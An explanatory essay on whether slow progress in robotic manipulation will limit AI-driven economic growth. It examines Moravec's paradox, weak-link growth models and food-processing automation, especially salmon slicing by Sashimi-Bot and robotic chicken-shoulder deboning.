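# Will slow progress in robotic manipulation limit AI's economic impact? Evidence from food processing

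## What is the argument about robots and AI-driven growth?

Robotic manipulation covers grasping, moving, cutting and assembling objects, but not how robots move around. It has fallen far behind the AI that works with words and symbols. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Anthropic's model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had checked the proof's 17 million lines by computer. Yet workers in poultry plants still cut chicken breasts from the bone with knives. OSHA's *Cutting & Deboning*, a US government guide to the hazards of the work, describes them taking the meat off the carcass on the "cone line", a conveyor that holds each bird on an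 upright cone.

Some plants use machines for this. Poland's largest poultry producer has installed one on its breast line, according to the manufacturer, JBT Marel (*ATHENA boosts consistency and efficiency at Cedrob*, 2026). But hand work is still common. *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (Yang, Hu and Ravichandar, 2025) reports that workers in each plant cut through the shoulder joint to separate wing from body on about 300,000 birds a day, standing in rooms kept between 40 and 50°F.

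Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this gap matters for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They usually measure that change by economic growth. Arjun Ramani, a correspondent at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, addressed the question in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, mid-2023). They point out that trend growth in output per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded three percent a year, even with steam, electricity and the internet. To be transformative, an AI confined to desk work would have to break that record while people still did physical work such as bricklaying, plumbing and deboning chickens.

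### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made similar remarks in the same decade, but the observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

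The difficulty of robotic manipulation came as an unpleasant surprise to early AI researchers. By 1965, programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that even the best of these robots needed hours to find and lift a few blocks on a tabletop, and often failed completely. Nearly twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the opponent's moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

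Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Picking up a cup seems easy only because everyone can do it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people are poor at it in absolute terms, but they had no competition before computers.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation is on the right track but too simple. Basic communication is ancient too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Evolution also can't have written motor skills directly into the genes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the information in the brain's connections at something like 100 terabytes, so genes can specify how a brain learns but very little of what it ends up knowing. Erdil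 argues that a skill is hard to automate if natural selection has had a long time to improve the brain's ability to learn it, and if being better at it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Grasping meets both conditions, unlike algebra, which meets neither. Erdil concluded in December 2024 that AI would be able to do the abstract parts of mathematics early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. The forecast about mathematics has held up very well.

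Still, the paradox is a rule of thumb, and Moravec never treated it as a law. He thought the main obstacle was computing power. He estimated that the first general-purpose robots would need about a billion operations per second, and he expected them to arrive between 2000 and 2010 and handle most objects. He expected machines that combined such skills with humanlike reasoning to follow in the 2030s. Desktop computers reached a billion operations per second around 2000, but robots still could not handle most objects, and humanlike reasoning came before that skill.

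Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, goes further and argues that nobody has tested the claim. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each scored for how hard people find it and how hard computers find it. Plenty of tasks are easy for both (tic-tac-toe, measuring the brightness of an image) and plenty are hard for both (predicting stock prices). Researchers ignore these tasks because they find them dull or hopeless, and a pattern appears because only the tasks where people and computers differ are left. Narayanan also gives a good counterexample in computer vision, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012 and people stopped mentioning it.

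Narayanan's essay is less convincing on reasoning, which it describes as still largely unsolved in open-ended fields such as scientific research. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 has made some of that claim outdated. But a proof checker gives a program instant and accurate feedback on every attempt, which is the condition under which Narayanan expects AI to excel. This suggests a simpler explanation than evolution for the gap between reasoning and manipulation. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that language models had a vast store of text to learn from and can practise mathematics cheaply inside a computer, while robots have no comparable store of movements and must fail in the physical world, where failure is slow and breaks things. If that explains most of the gap, it could narrow quickly once somebody finds a cheap way to give robots the experience they lack.

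### The argument in three steps

The case for expecting slow robots to restrain AI's economic impact runs as follows.

1. Manipulation improves slowly, even while other kinds of AI improve fast.
2. Many physical tasks are essential, in the sense that the economy can neither drop them nor put something else in their place.
3. So slow manipulation holds back growth, and it also keeps AI dependent on people.

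Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, warned that computers might soon meet most of our needs for information while people still had to do the essential physical work of construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

Ramani and Wang make the economic argument, which they trace to William Baumol's work in the 1960s. They imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does not speed up construction, and the economy only doubles in size. One way to get their figure is to assume that half the workforce starts in each trade and that people want the two products in fixed proportion. One writer can now keep pace with a hundred builders, so nearly all the writers become builders. Construction almost doubles, and total output cannot grow by more than that. More generally, if a share *s* of labour starts out in tasks that AI cannot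 speed up, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, output rises by a factor of 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). However large *k* becomes, this factor never exceeds 1/*s*.

Economists call a task of this kind a weak link, because production cannot do without it and its slow improvement limits total output. Fixed proportions are the harshest assumption available, and Ramani and Wang note that the real numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes. If only a tenth of labour were in tasks that AI could not do, the formula would still allow output to rise tenfold before those tasks held back growth.

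The same reasoning applies to research. Ramani and Wang quote the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argue that growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", even when AI helps produce new ideas. For example, a laboratory that uses AI to summarise papers quickly still needs someone to move fluids between test tubes.

How long any such limit lasts depends on how slowly manipulation improves, and a growth model can make the claim of slow progress look better supported than it is. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all the essential work and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In a numerical example, Bara assumes that an hour of physical work requires ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that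 computing power grows about 22 percent a year. Machines then take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and workers keep half of all income in the decades between. The eighty-year delay follows directly from those two assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the same ten-million-fold difference would produce a delay of about 23 years. The evidence for the difference is also thin. Bara cites Erdil's essay for the computing needs of robots, but the essay contains an estimate for the human brain and none for robots.

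### Where the argument can break

Growth economists who stress weak links, such as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, expect the tasks that improve slowest to limit how fast the whole economy grows. Sceptics such as Ramani and Wang think it "highly unlikely" that growth could greatly accelerate without progress in manipulating the physical world, and they cite regulation and social resistance as further obstacles. Researchers who expect an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating physical growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, reply that very capable AI, once it arrived, would soon overcome the robotics problem.

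That last group may be right about the speed of robotics. Some of the evidence that Ramani and Wang relied on in 2023 looks weaker now. They cited a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars, in which all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong, and quoted the verdict that developers had comprehensively failed to make AI drivers. In January 2026, Narayanan wrote that driverless cars were on the road and much safer than human drivers. But Waymo had begun testing on public roads more than fifteen years earlier, so progress was gradual rather than explosive.

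According to an article in Inference Magazine, predictions of very fast progress in robotics never specify which problems have to be solved. Better touch sensors and artificial muscles need new materials, and however clever the designer is, engineers still have to build the parts and use them until they wear out. A reader replied that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a superhuman AI ought to manage at least as well. Better software could put existing robots to work almost at once if they lack only good enough control, but if their bodies are inadequate, progress has to wait for laboratories and factories to develop and build better ones.

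The argument can also fail because a task that looks essential turns out to be avoidable. A washing machine, for example, cleans a shirt without scrubbing it against a board as a person would. When this kind of bypass provides the same product or a substitute without reproducing hand motions, slow progress in manipulation matters less than one would expect from the number of manual jobs.

Alternatively, people may keep doing the physical work, perhaps with AI instructing them moment to moment. In the think-piece economy, output doubles because the writers move to the building sites. Human labour can support growth in this way, but only up to the number of workers available. It doesn't change the conclusion about self-sufficiency, because AI would still need human labour to maintain and expand itself.

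### Why food processing is a useful test

Food processing provides a record of past attempts at automation, whereas arguments about what robots will do in ten years are hard to settle. A chicken carcass is deformable, meaning it changes shape when touched, and no two are quite alike. Engineers have tried fixed automation, which repeats one motion with at most small adjustments for each item, and adaptive robots, which sense each item and plan their motion to suit it. The difference shows whenever a flock of larger birds comes down the line. A Georgia Tech engineer told the trade publication WATTAgNet that staff who adjust a machine by hand tend to do so after the size has changed and a problem has appeared, whereas a trained worker adjusts to every bird.

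Lack of demand does not explain the slow progress. *AI Robotic Automation Key to Poultry Processing Evolution*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes deboning as the most skilled job in the plant, with annual staff turnover of 50 percent or more. Some plants have run out of local workers and bus people in from neighbouring counties.

Attempts to automate deboning also have a long history, which Yang and colleagues date to the 1990s. In The National Provisioner's *Cutting, deboning* (2012), the head of Georgia Tech's food processing group described the goal as a "lot size of one", meaning that the machine handles each bird individually, and called it very hard. Thirteen years later, Yang and colleagues at the same university presented the first demonstration of a learned control program deboning a real chicken shoulder.

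The results are measurable because plants closely track yield, the share of saleable food they recover from the raw material. In the ASME article, Jeyam Subbiah, who directs a research centre on poultry automation, estimates that human deboners leave about 13 percent of the meat on the carcass and automated ones 16 to 17 percent. Ai-Ping Hu, an engineer at Georgia Tech, values one percent of yield at around $1.5 million per plant per year. Together, these figures mean a machine costs a plant roughly $4.5 million to $6 million a year in lost meat, which must be weighed against any savings in wages. Hu is developing an adaptive robot and so has an interest in the shortcomings of fixed machines, but the behaviour of some plants also suggests that these losses matter. Hu reports that they paid a great deal for fixed automation, found that they were losing too much meat, and then removed the machines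 and put people back on the line.

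## Why is soft, irregular food hard for a machine to handle?

Car and electronics factories have automated much more of their work than meat plants have. Aly, Low and colleagues (2023), in *Robotics and sensing technologies in red meat processing*, attribute this to two properties of the parts those factories handle, both of which meat lacks. The parts are consistent, so engineers can program a robot with their size and position in advance. They are also rigid, so they behave predictably when the robot touches them.

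### Finding the line of the cut

Carcasses differ in size with the animal's age, sex, breed and feed. A camera can measure those differences, but the inside varies too. Aly and colleagues cite a dissection of beef striploins of roughly equal length, with fat from 2 to 75 mm thick. A machine that trimmed them all to the same depth would cut into good meat on some and leave several centimetres of fat on others. Meat processors generally need cuts to fall within 5 mm of the intended line, according to *Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm* (Wright, Parekh and colleagues, 2024).

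Bones and joints lie under flesh, so the machine needs a way to locate them. Aly and colleagues compare the available sensors, and each has a serious weakness.

| Sensor | What it provides | Main limits in a meat plant |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Outline and surface of the carcass | Needs a clear view; records nothing below the surface |
| X-ray | Flat image of the skeleton | Expensive; gives no depth, so it cannot guide fat trimming |
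| Ultrasound | Layers of tissue under the sensor | Air pockets, temperature and moisture distort the reading |
| Optical probe | Depth of fat where a needle goes in | Uneven meat needs many insertions, which damage it |
| Force sensor on the knife | Resistance at the blade | Grain, water content and temperature all change the reading |

Cameras can misread even the surface of the meat. Wright and colleagues used colour to distinguish fat from meat, but acknowledge that this fails when the two are almost the same colour. *Innovative Technologies Reshaping Meat Industrialization*, a review of the industry's equipment, adds that changes in lighting, moisture and bloodstains disrupt vision systems. Even a perfect scan becomes inaccurate once cutting starts, because the blade pushes on the meat and moves the hidden joint.

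### Predicting how soft tissue moves

Six numbers describe where a rigid object is and how it is turned, three for its position and three for its orientation. A fish fillet needs far more because its parts can move relative to one another. McKenna and Oyekan (2026), in *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation*, call the set of possible shapes infinite-dimensional. In practice, engineers approximate a soft object with a cloud of particles, but even a crude cloud of 1,000 particles takes 3,000 numbers to describe. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, notes that the parts changing shape are also often out of sight while the robot works on them.

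To plan a push or a cut, a robot's control program must roughly predict what will happen next. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, write this as *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s* is the state of the scene, *a* is the robot's action and *f* is the physics that links one moment to the next. For a wooden block on a table, *f* depends on little more than the block's shape, weight and friction. For meat, it depends on the stiffness of every part, which varies with the direction of the force. When researchers applied force to beef muscle from three directions relative to its fibres, it deformed differently in each. Muscle and fat are also viscoelastic, meaning that they behave partly like a spring and partly like a thick liquid, so their shape depends on how long something has been pressing on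 them. The stiffness of fat also varies with the animal's breed and diet, so engineers can't measure these properties once and reuse them for the next carcass.

Small errors in *f* also add up, because each prediction starts from the one before. *AIM* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new soft-body model largely to deal with this, and it cut tracking error by 20 percent compared with an earlier system, PhysTwin. *SimWeaver* (2026) shows much more visible failures in two simulators. In one, a simulated garment became so unstable that the robot failed to grasp it. In the other, cloth passed through solid parts.

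Cutting is harder still to simulate, because it changes the object. Neighbouring bits of muscle pull on each other until the knife separates them. Yang and colleagues at Georgia Tech explain that most simulators for robot learning can bend soft materials but not split them. One standard method divides the object into small cells and has to redraw them along the cut, which takes so much computation that researchers often allow only flat cuts. Simulators that use particles let material separate more naturally, but most don't calculate the force on the knife, which a robot needs to cut by feel. The simulator that the Georgia Tech team wrote for its work on the chicken shoulder did both, but it got only the relative forces right (bone resists more than meat). The team therefore rounded each force reading to one of eleven levels before feeding it to the control program, which removed detail the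 simulator would have got wrong.

Researchers have made real progress in simulating soft objects that stay in one piece. Zhang and colleagues represent each object as a web of small masses joined by springs, and adjust the springs until the simulated object moves like the real one in a video of a person handling it. They tested several robot control programs on packing a plush toy, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a rigid block. Success rates in the simulator closely tracked those in the real world. This is good evidence that simulating soft objects is a solvable problem, but none of the tasks involved cutting. The method also needs a video of someone handling each particular object. That is manageable for a plush toy that can be reused for hundreds of trials, but a processing plant would need a new video for every chicken it cuts.

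### Cutting by feel

Skilled meat cutters rely on touch as well as sight. They follow the bone with the knife and feel when the blade passes from one tissue into another. Engineers can fit a force sensor between a robot's wrist and its knife, but the readings are hard to interpret. Resistance rises when the blade meets gristle, and it also changes with the temperature of the meat and the direction of the grain.

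A research project called ARMS tried to separate two beef muscles along the seam between them. One robot pulled the muscles apart while another cut. A camera followed the seam, and a simple spring model indicated where the knife would go through. Aly and colleagues report that the robots got better at following the seam, but that unexpected resistance stopped the knife before it reached the end.

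In more recent work, robots learn how force and motion go together instead of relying on a model. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to fruit and vegetables. People steered a robot arm by remote control through 50 to 200 peeling strokes, and a program learned to imitate them from camera images and force readings. No simple measurement captures what makes a good peel, so an expert graded the results for thickness and general appearance, and the team used the grades to refine the program. The robot then succeeded in all ten trials on each of three foods (cucumbers, apples and potatoes), while replaying recorded motions failed in all ten attempts on cucumbers.

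The robot did worse on produce it had not been trained on. The program trained on apples peeled nine out of ten pears, but the one trained on cucumbers peeled only five out of ten zucchini, though the two look very alike. Lin and colleagues suspect that the zucchini's firmer skin and softer flesh change the forces on the blade. Ten trials is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that appearance is a poor guide to how food will respond to a blade.

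In *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting*, Luo and Yuan (2026) had a robot make two short trial cuts with a fruit knife and use the resistance to decide whether to switch to a serrated one. It chose correctly for all four foods missing from its training data. They then trained a program to adjust the cutting force and sawing speed during the cut, and compared it with two fixed routines, one pressing straight down with the fruit knife and the other sawing with the serrated one. The adaptive program generally scored better, but the fixed routines also produced good slices every time.

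Cutting may be the easier part of the job, at least for foods without bones. In Luo and Yuan's tests, a vice held the food. They observed that the position of the holding hand affects the quality of the slice, especially with soft foods, and they suggest adding a second arm next. Their three human volunteers still cut faster than the robot, partly because it had to stay below 30 newtons of force and a sawing speed of 2 centimetres per second.

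### Holding it still

A robot may drop wet meat if it grips too lightly and bruise it if it grips too hard. If the meat shifts during a cut, the blade cuts in the wrong place and the plant loses yield. Hooks and clamps are the usual solution for red meat, according to Aly and colleagues. Spiked grippers leave marks on the product. Suction is cheap, gentle and easy to clean, but may be too weak for large cuts. Flexible fingers fit the meat better because they mould around it, but they can't carry much, and their 3D-printed material raises concerns about cleanliness.

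Some seafood is especially hard to handle because it combines several difficult properties. *A Scooping-Binding Robotic Gripper for Handling Various Food Products* describes tests on 20 foods and picks out raw oyster and pollock roe, which are both soft, thin, fragile and slippery.

Conditions in the plant make handling food harder. Barbar, Bass and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-driven automation is how we achieve the next level of efficiency*, point out that a machine has to keep up with a fast line, fit into a building with little free floor space, and use cameras and sensors that withstand cold, water and sanitizing. Damp can rust the tools, and the room's temperature affects how stiff the meat is.

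### Sashimi-Bot

Most of the experiments above isolate one difficulty, but Sashimi-Bot tackles several together. It takes a salmon loin dropped anywhere on a cutting board, slices it and puts the slices on a tray. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, built it with partners including MIT, the French institute Inria and Queensland University of Technology. Herland, Parag and colleagues described the system in a November 2025 preprint, *Sashimi-Bot*, and *npj Robotics* published the work in 2026, according to the trade site Electronics360. The team chose salmon because it is awkward to handle. In SINTEF's *Meet Sashimi-Bot*, project leader Ekrem Misimi says that hardly anything in nature is more challenging to work with.

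The system has three arms. One has a soft, human-like hand, which holds a pushing tool and later an ordinary chef's knife. Another steadies the loin with two long fingers and an elastic band. The third picks up the slices with wooden chopsticks. *HASHI* (Allison, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a chopstick gripper for seafood plants. The system uses a separate control method for each stage of the work, whereas the foundation-model approach to robotics starts from one model trained on broad data.

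The loin has to lie straight before the robot can slice it. Gripping the loin might tear the flesh, so the robot nudges it from the side. An overhead camera captures the loin's outline, software reduces the outline to 32 points, and a neural network chooses which point to push from and how far to push. The network learned entirely in simulation. After each push, it received a reward based on how well the loin's outline matched the target outline, measured as the area the two shapes shared divided by the total area they covered.

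The simulation was crude. It used eight soft rectangular blocks, and the researchers adjusted their stiffness and friction by hand until the blocks looked right compared with video of the real food. It included the pushing tool but no robot arm. The researchers also designed the task around the simulator's limits by restricting the network to pushes straight into the edge of the loin, because a tool sliding along the side creates contact forces that are hard to simulate correctly.

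Training took 40 hours on one graphics card and covered 96,000 practice runs of eight pushes each. On the real robot a push takes about six seconds, so the same practice would have taken 54 days of non-stop pushing, and the fish would not have lasted that long.

The researchers first tried the trained network on a cloth object filled with rice. The robot straightened the object in all 30 trials, with an average of 1.8 pushes when it started in an L shape, 5.0 for a C and 7.5 for a Z. Real salmon was wetter and heavier and stuck more to the wooden board, which made wrinkles hard to smooth out. The robot still got the loin straight enough to cut from every starting shape, in one to four pushes.

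**Cutting.** Most cutting robots have the knife fixed rigidly to the arm. *Closed-Loop Control of Robotic Cutting through Tactile Force Estimation* (2025) instead describes a gripper that holds the knife between soft silicone pads, with four touch sensors that estimate the force on the blade. Sashimi-Bot's soft hand also lets the knife shift a little, so the control program can't predict exactly when the edge will reach the board. To detect contact, the team pressed a touch sensor called GelSight against the back of the knife. A small camera behind the sensor's gel pad films how the gel deforms. A neural network, trained on 12,397 of these images from 157 cuts, uses each new image to classify whether the knife is touching the board. After contact, the program adjusts the rest of the stroke so that the knife goes no lower.

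On 20 cuts that the network had not trained on, its accuracy was 95 percent but its recall was only 67 percent, meaning it missed a third of the images taken during contact. These figures imply that only about 15 percent of the images showed contact, so a program that always answered "no contact" would have been about 85 percent accurate. Herland and colleagues explain that images from the instant after contact look virtually the same as images from before it, and in further tests the network reliably detected contact once the knife pressed harder. A slight delay may be harmless when the knife only has to stop at a board, but it would matter more if the blade were about to chip a bone. Sashimi-Bot also did not attempt to tell muscle from gristle, which is much harder than telling fish from wood.

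The knife cleanly separated the slice in all 20 test cuts of slices 7 mm thick. Performance was worse for slices thinner than 5 mm. The first cut into a loin was harder than later ones because the natural end of the fish has no clean edge.

A camera on the wrist of the chopstick arm guides the arm to each slice. In a separate test with salmon, cod and pork, the arm picked up the slice and placed it on the tray in 74 out of 75 trials, without tearing any. The one failure happened because a shadow interfered with the software. The researchers had to recalibrate the colour settings for each kind of meat.

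In a test of the whole system on salmon, Sashimi-Bot cut 34 slices between 6 and 16 mm thick. Six stuck to the knife, and the robot removed all of them with chopsticks. It also picked up 26 of the 28 slices that stayed on the board, for a total of 32 successes out of 34. Both failures were very thin slices that slipped.

The knife made a cut in 5.3 seconds on average but then had to wait for the chopsticks, so cutting took up only about a fifth of the normal 27.9-second cycle. When the slice stuck to the blade, the cycle took 37.7 seconds.

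### From a demonstration to a production machine

Sashimi-Bot is impressive as research, and Herland and colleagues say they were aiming for robust autonomy, not speed. At 27.9 seconds a slice, it would produce about 130 slices an hour. Some of that delay looks fixable, since a second chopstick arm or a conveyor to carry the slices away would let the knife work more of the time.

Reliability over long periods is harder to judge. At the robot's own pace, two dropped slices in 34 would mean one roughly every eight minutes, and somebody would have to deal with it. Sticking to thicker slices would probably help. But a short test is weak evidence about rare failures, even when nothing goes wrong. A robot that fails one time in ten still has about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 trials in a row. Lin and colleagues calculate that peeling ten cucumbers out of ten is consistent with a true success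 rate as low as 72 percent. A plant operator would want to know how often the machine stops during weeks of work, and neither team tested that.

Sashimi-Bot would probably need a redesign to meet hygiene requirements. Aly and colleagues recommend closed machines made of food-grade materials that staff can easily disinfect, with cleaning between cuts and at the end of each shift. Sashimi-Bot has wooden chopsticks, a wooden board, a soft hand and a gel pad. The team reports no tests of whether these parts withstand washing, and doesn't estimate how the system's cost would compare with that of a person using a knife. Herland and colleagues accept that highly specialised hardware is often the most efficient choice, but think robots using ordinary human tools may have an advantage where products change so often that refitting a specialised machine becomes expensive.

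Barbar and colleagues argue that the next generation of meat-plant automation will be "a software product rather than a hardware product". The lead author works for Marble Technologies, a meat-plant automation company, but Sashimi-Bot gives the claim some support. It cut fish with an ordinary knife and general-purpose arms, and it learned to straighten a loin in under two days of computing. Better software might also get more information from existing force sensors. But it would not give a flat X-ray image the depth needed for trimming fat, or make a gel pad survive disinfectant.

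## How far has chicken deboning been automated?

Chicken plants have relied on specialised machines for decades, and they now do most of the work. WATTAgNet reported in 2017 that equipment companies had automated virtually every task in first processing, the stage that turns a live bird into a clean carcass. People still hung the live birds, inspected and trimmed carcasses, and adjusted the equipment. Evisceration, the removal of the organs, had once taken 100 or more workers per plant but by then could run with fewer than 20.

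Many plants had automated the next steps, cutting up the carcass and boning the legs, to a similar degree. WATTAgNet's *The new generation of automated deboning machines*, a 2018 survey of four manufacturers, describes a Foodmate machine that X-rays each leg, adjusts its blades to fit the bones and cuts around the knee at 100 legs a minute.

Breast deboning lagged behind. The usual US speed limit of 140 birds a minute applies only to the evisceration line. *The Need for Speed*, a US International Trade Commission briefing, contrasts that line with the less automated rooms where workers cut and debone. A cone line handles about 35 to 40 birds a minute, so a plant that deboned every bird by hand would need about four to keep up with one evisceration line.

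### Cone lines and breast machines

On a cone line, one worker loads the birds and others further along each do part of the cutting. The shoulder cut takes the most skill. A misplaced cut there leaves meat on the frame or bone chips in the fillet.

Around 2019, the trade magazine Meat+Poultry reported that workers deboned and trimmed 170 chicken breasts an hour each by hand. Meyn, an equipment maker, claimed 7,000 an hour for its fastest breast machine, with three people loading it and seven trimming. Matching that output by hand would take about 41 people, so the machine would save about 31, which is roughly consistent with Meyn's claim of up to 33 per shift.

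Other machines save less labour. All four manufacturers in the 2018 survey thought automation could halve the labour on a deboning line. One of them, Baader, sells a machine that processes 85 to 100 front halves a minute, but 16 people still work alongside it. Fourteen trim fillets or clip off the tenders, the narrow strips of meat beneath the breast.

The first breast-deboning machines made the same cuts on every bird. Newer ones take a measurement such as shoulder width, estimate the skeleton from it, and adjust their blades within milliseconds. They still count as fixed automation, and plants often have to sort birds by weight first. They also can't detect a missing wing or internal damage, so they may spoil the meat from a defective carcass, which somebody then has to rework.

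Even the manufacturers admitted that their machines recovered less meat than a good crew. Larry Campbell, a vice president at Marel, said that a machine would "never do as good a job as a human will", but that it was available every day. Oliver Hahn, the head of Baader Linco, argued that a skilled worker would recover more meat than the best machine over a short period, but that yields would even out over time because plants constantly have to replace and retrain people. That is plausible given how quickly deboners leave, though Hahn had a commercial interest in making the argument.

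### The yield gap

Jeyam Subbiah estimates that machines leave 16 to 17 percent of the meat on the carcass and people leave about 13 percent, which suggests that machines still wasted more meat than people in the early 2020s. This is one researcher's estimate, and it doesn't distinguish experienced crews from new ones. USDA's *Center for Scalable and Intelligent Automation in Poultry Processing (CSIAPP)*, the federal record of the project that Subbiah directs, gives a much lower human benchmark for the shoulder cut, a yield loss of only 2 percent. The two figures presumably measure different things. The 13 percent may include scraps that no one could recover with a knife, while the 2 percent may cover only the meat that a perfect shoulder cut would have saved.

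Early machines wasted meat, and plants also had to pay more people to trim the fillets and check them for bone. Together these costs often exceeded the savings in wages. Ai-Ping Hu of Georgia Tech told The National Provisioner that the plants that gave up on fixed machines had run them for a few years first. If so, they had ample time to get the settings right, and early setup problems are unlikely to explain why they gave up.

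But European plants chose differently with much the same equipment. WATTAgNet reported in 2017 that they had widely accepted automated breast deboning because their birds were smaller and labour cost more per pound of meat. A year later, Simon Langhorn, an account manager at Marel, said Europe was almost 100 percent mechanical, while the "vast majority" of US processors still deboned by hand. So breast machines work well enough for an industry to rely on them, at least where birds are small and labour is expensive. US plants could still get more meat per dollar by deboning manually.

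Langhorn expected the US to follow Europe in five or ten years, but changes in the size of the birds have made that harder. NCC Washington Report's *US poultry industry invests $2.7 billion in processing* (2025) reports that birds above 7.75 pounds make up 29 percent of weekly production, up from 8 percent in 2006. Birds between 4.26 and 6.25 pounds fell from 50 percent to 29 percent over the same period. National production is therefore spread over a wider range of sizes, although an individual plant may handle less variety because farmers raise some flocks specifically for deboning.

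There appears to be no public count of how many US plants now debone breasts automatically. The latest broad estimate is Langhorn's "vast majority", a salesman's impression from 2018. Subbiah later told ASME that the industry had few robotic deboning systems, but that does not show how many plants had bought fixed machines.

### The Georgia Tech robot

Engineers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) have spent about two decades trying to build a robot that adapts the shoulder cut to each bird. Zhou, Holmes and colleagues published an early conference paper, *Automation of the bird shoulder joint deboning*, in 2007. GTRI presented a working prototype in 2012. Two pieces explain how it worked: Robinson's *Robot uses 3-D imaging and sensor-based cutting technology to debone poultry* (2012) and Popular Science's *A Robot Masters the Art of Chicken Deboning*, an interview with the group's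 head, Gary McMurray.

1. Two stereo cameras found three points on the outside of the bird.
2. A statistical model used those points to predict where the hidden bones lay, to within about 3 mm. The shoulder joint's position varies by about 6 mm either way, so the prediction removed roughly half of the uncertainty.
3. Software planned a knife path for that bird. One robot arm held the bird and turned it to the right angle, while a simpler robot moved the knife.
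4. A force sensor on the knife handle registered the rise in resistance as the blade reached bone. The knife then went around the bone, pressing steadily against its surface and cutting the ligaments where they attach.

McMurray had ruled out X-rays because they were too slow. A lamb plant might have 30 seconds or more for each carcass, but a poultry line has about two. Foodmate's machine has since weakened that objection, at least for legs.

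BakeryandSnacks' *Robot that uses sensors to debone chicken being tested by US researchers* (2012) reported that a commercial version was at least a few years away. Around 2014, according to The National Provisioner's *Intelligent cutting 2.0*, a rebuilt robot recovered about as much meat as a human deboner, but it was not yet fast enough or able to work on moving cones. By 2017, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) had tested its deboning technology at a third to a half of the speed it expected a plant to need.

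The robot's first trials in a processing plant took place in northern Georgia, and Hu described them at an industry meeting in September 2020. WATTAgNet's *Automated deboning machine shows promise in plant trials* reports that the robot processed 15 birds a minute at 75 percent speed. Full speed would have been 20 a minute, about half the rate of a human line. The trial version was the size of a human arm and cost $25,000, down from more than $200,000 for early prototypes, which were as big as a refrigerator.

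Georgia Tech (2023) then announced a $5 million grant from the US Department of Agriculture, shared with the University of Arkansas, the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Fort Valley State University. The four-year project runs until 2027. For deboning, the team aims to match people at 35 birds a minute with 2 percent lost yield, and wants the system to spend at least six months in a plant before it goes on sale.

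### What the robot could do by 2026

The chicken-shoulder robot that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025 came out of this work, and Hu is one of its designers. Its knife starts on a path that the older method plans from the bird's outward features. A learned program then corrects the path during the cut. At each moment the program receives the knife's position and angle, the next point on the planned path, the force on the blade and the current correction. It updates the correction by the rule

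*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ + *ηa*ₜ

where *e* is the correction, *a* is the program's latest adjustment and *η* is a scaling factor. The knife's next target is the planned position plus *e*ₜ₊₁. The correction includes rotation as well as sideways movement, because the blade has to turn to pass between the two bones. During training in the simulator, the researchers rewarded the program for missing bone and penalised large corrections, so it learned to leave a good path alone.

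The team compared the program with the uncorrected path and with a version that could make corrections but received no force readings. Nobody knows exactly where a chicken's bones are, and each shoulder can be cut only once, so the team also built a reusable model from two clay balls, 8 mm apart, inside a block of moulding sand. They moved the balls by up to 10 mm to mimic errors in predicting where the joint is. The table shows the share of cuts that avoided bone.

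| Test | Planned path only | Corrections without force | Corrections with force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 50 cuts | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| Clay and sand, 20 cuts | 5% | 35% | 75% |
| Real chicken shoulders | 10% | no result given | 50% |

On the clay model, force readings more than doubled the success rate. They probably helped on real chickens too, but we can't tell from the available figures how much of the improvement came from the force readings and how much from a better path learned in training. The success rates on real chickens are all multiples of ten percent, which suggests that each method was tested on only about ten cuts.

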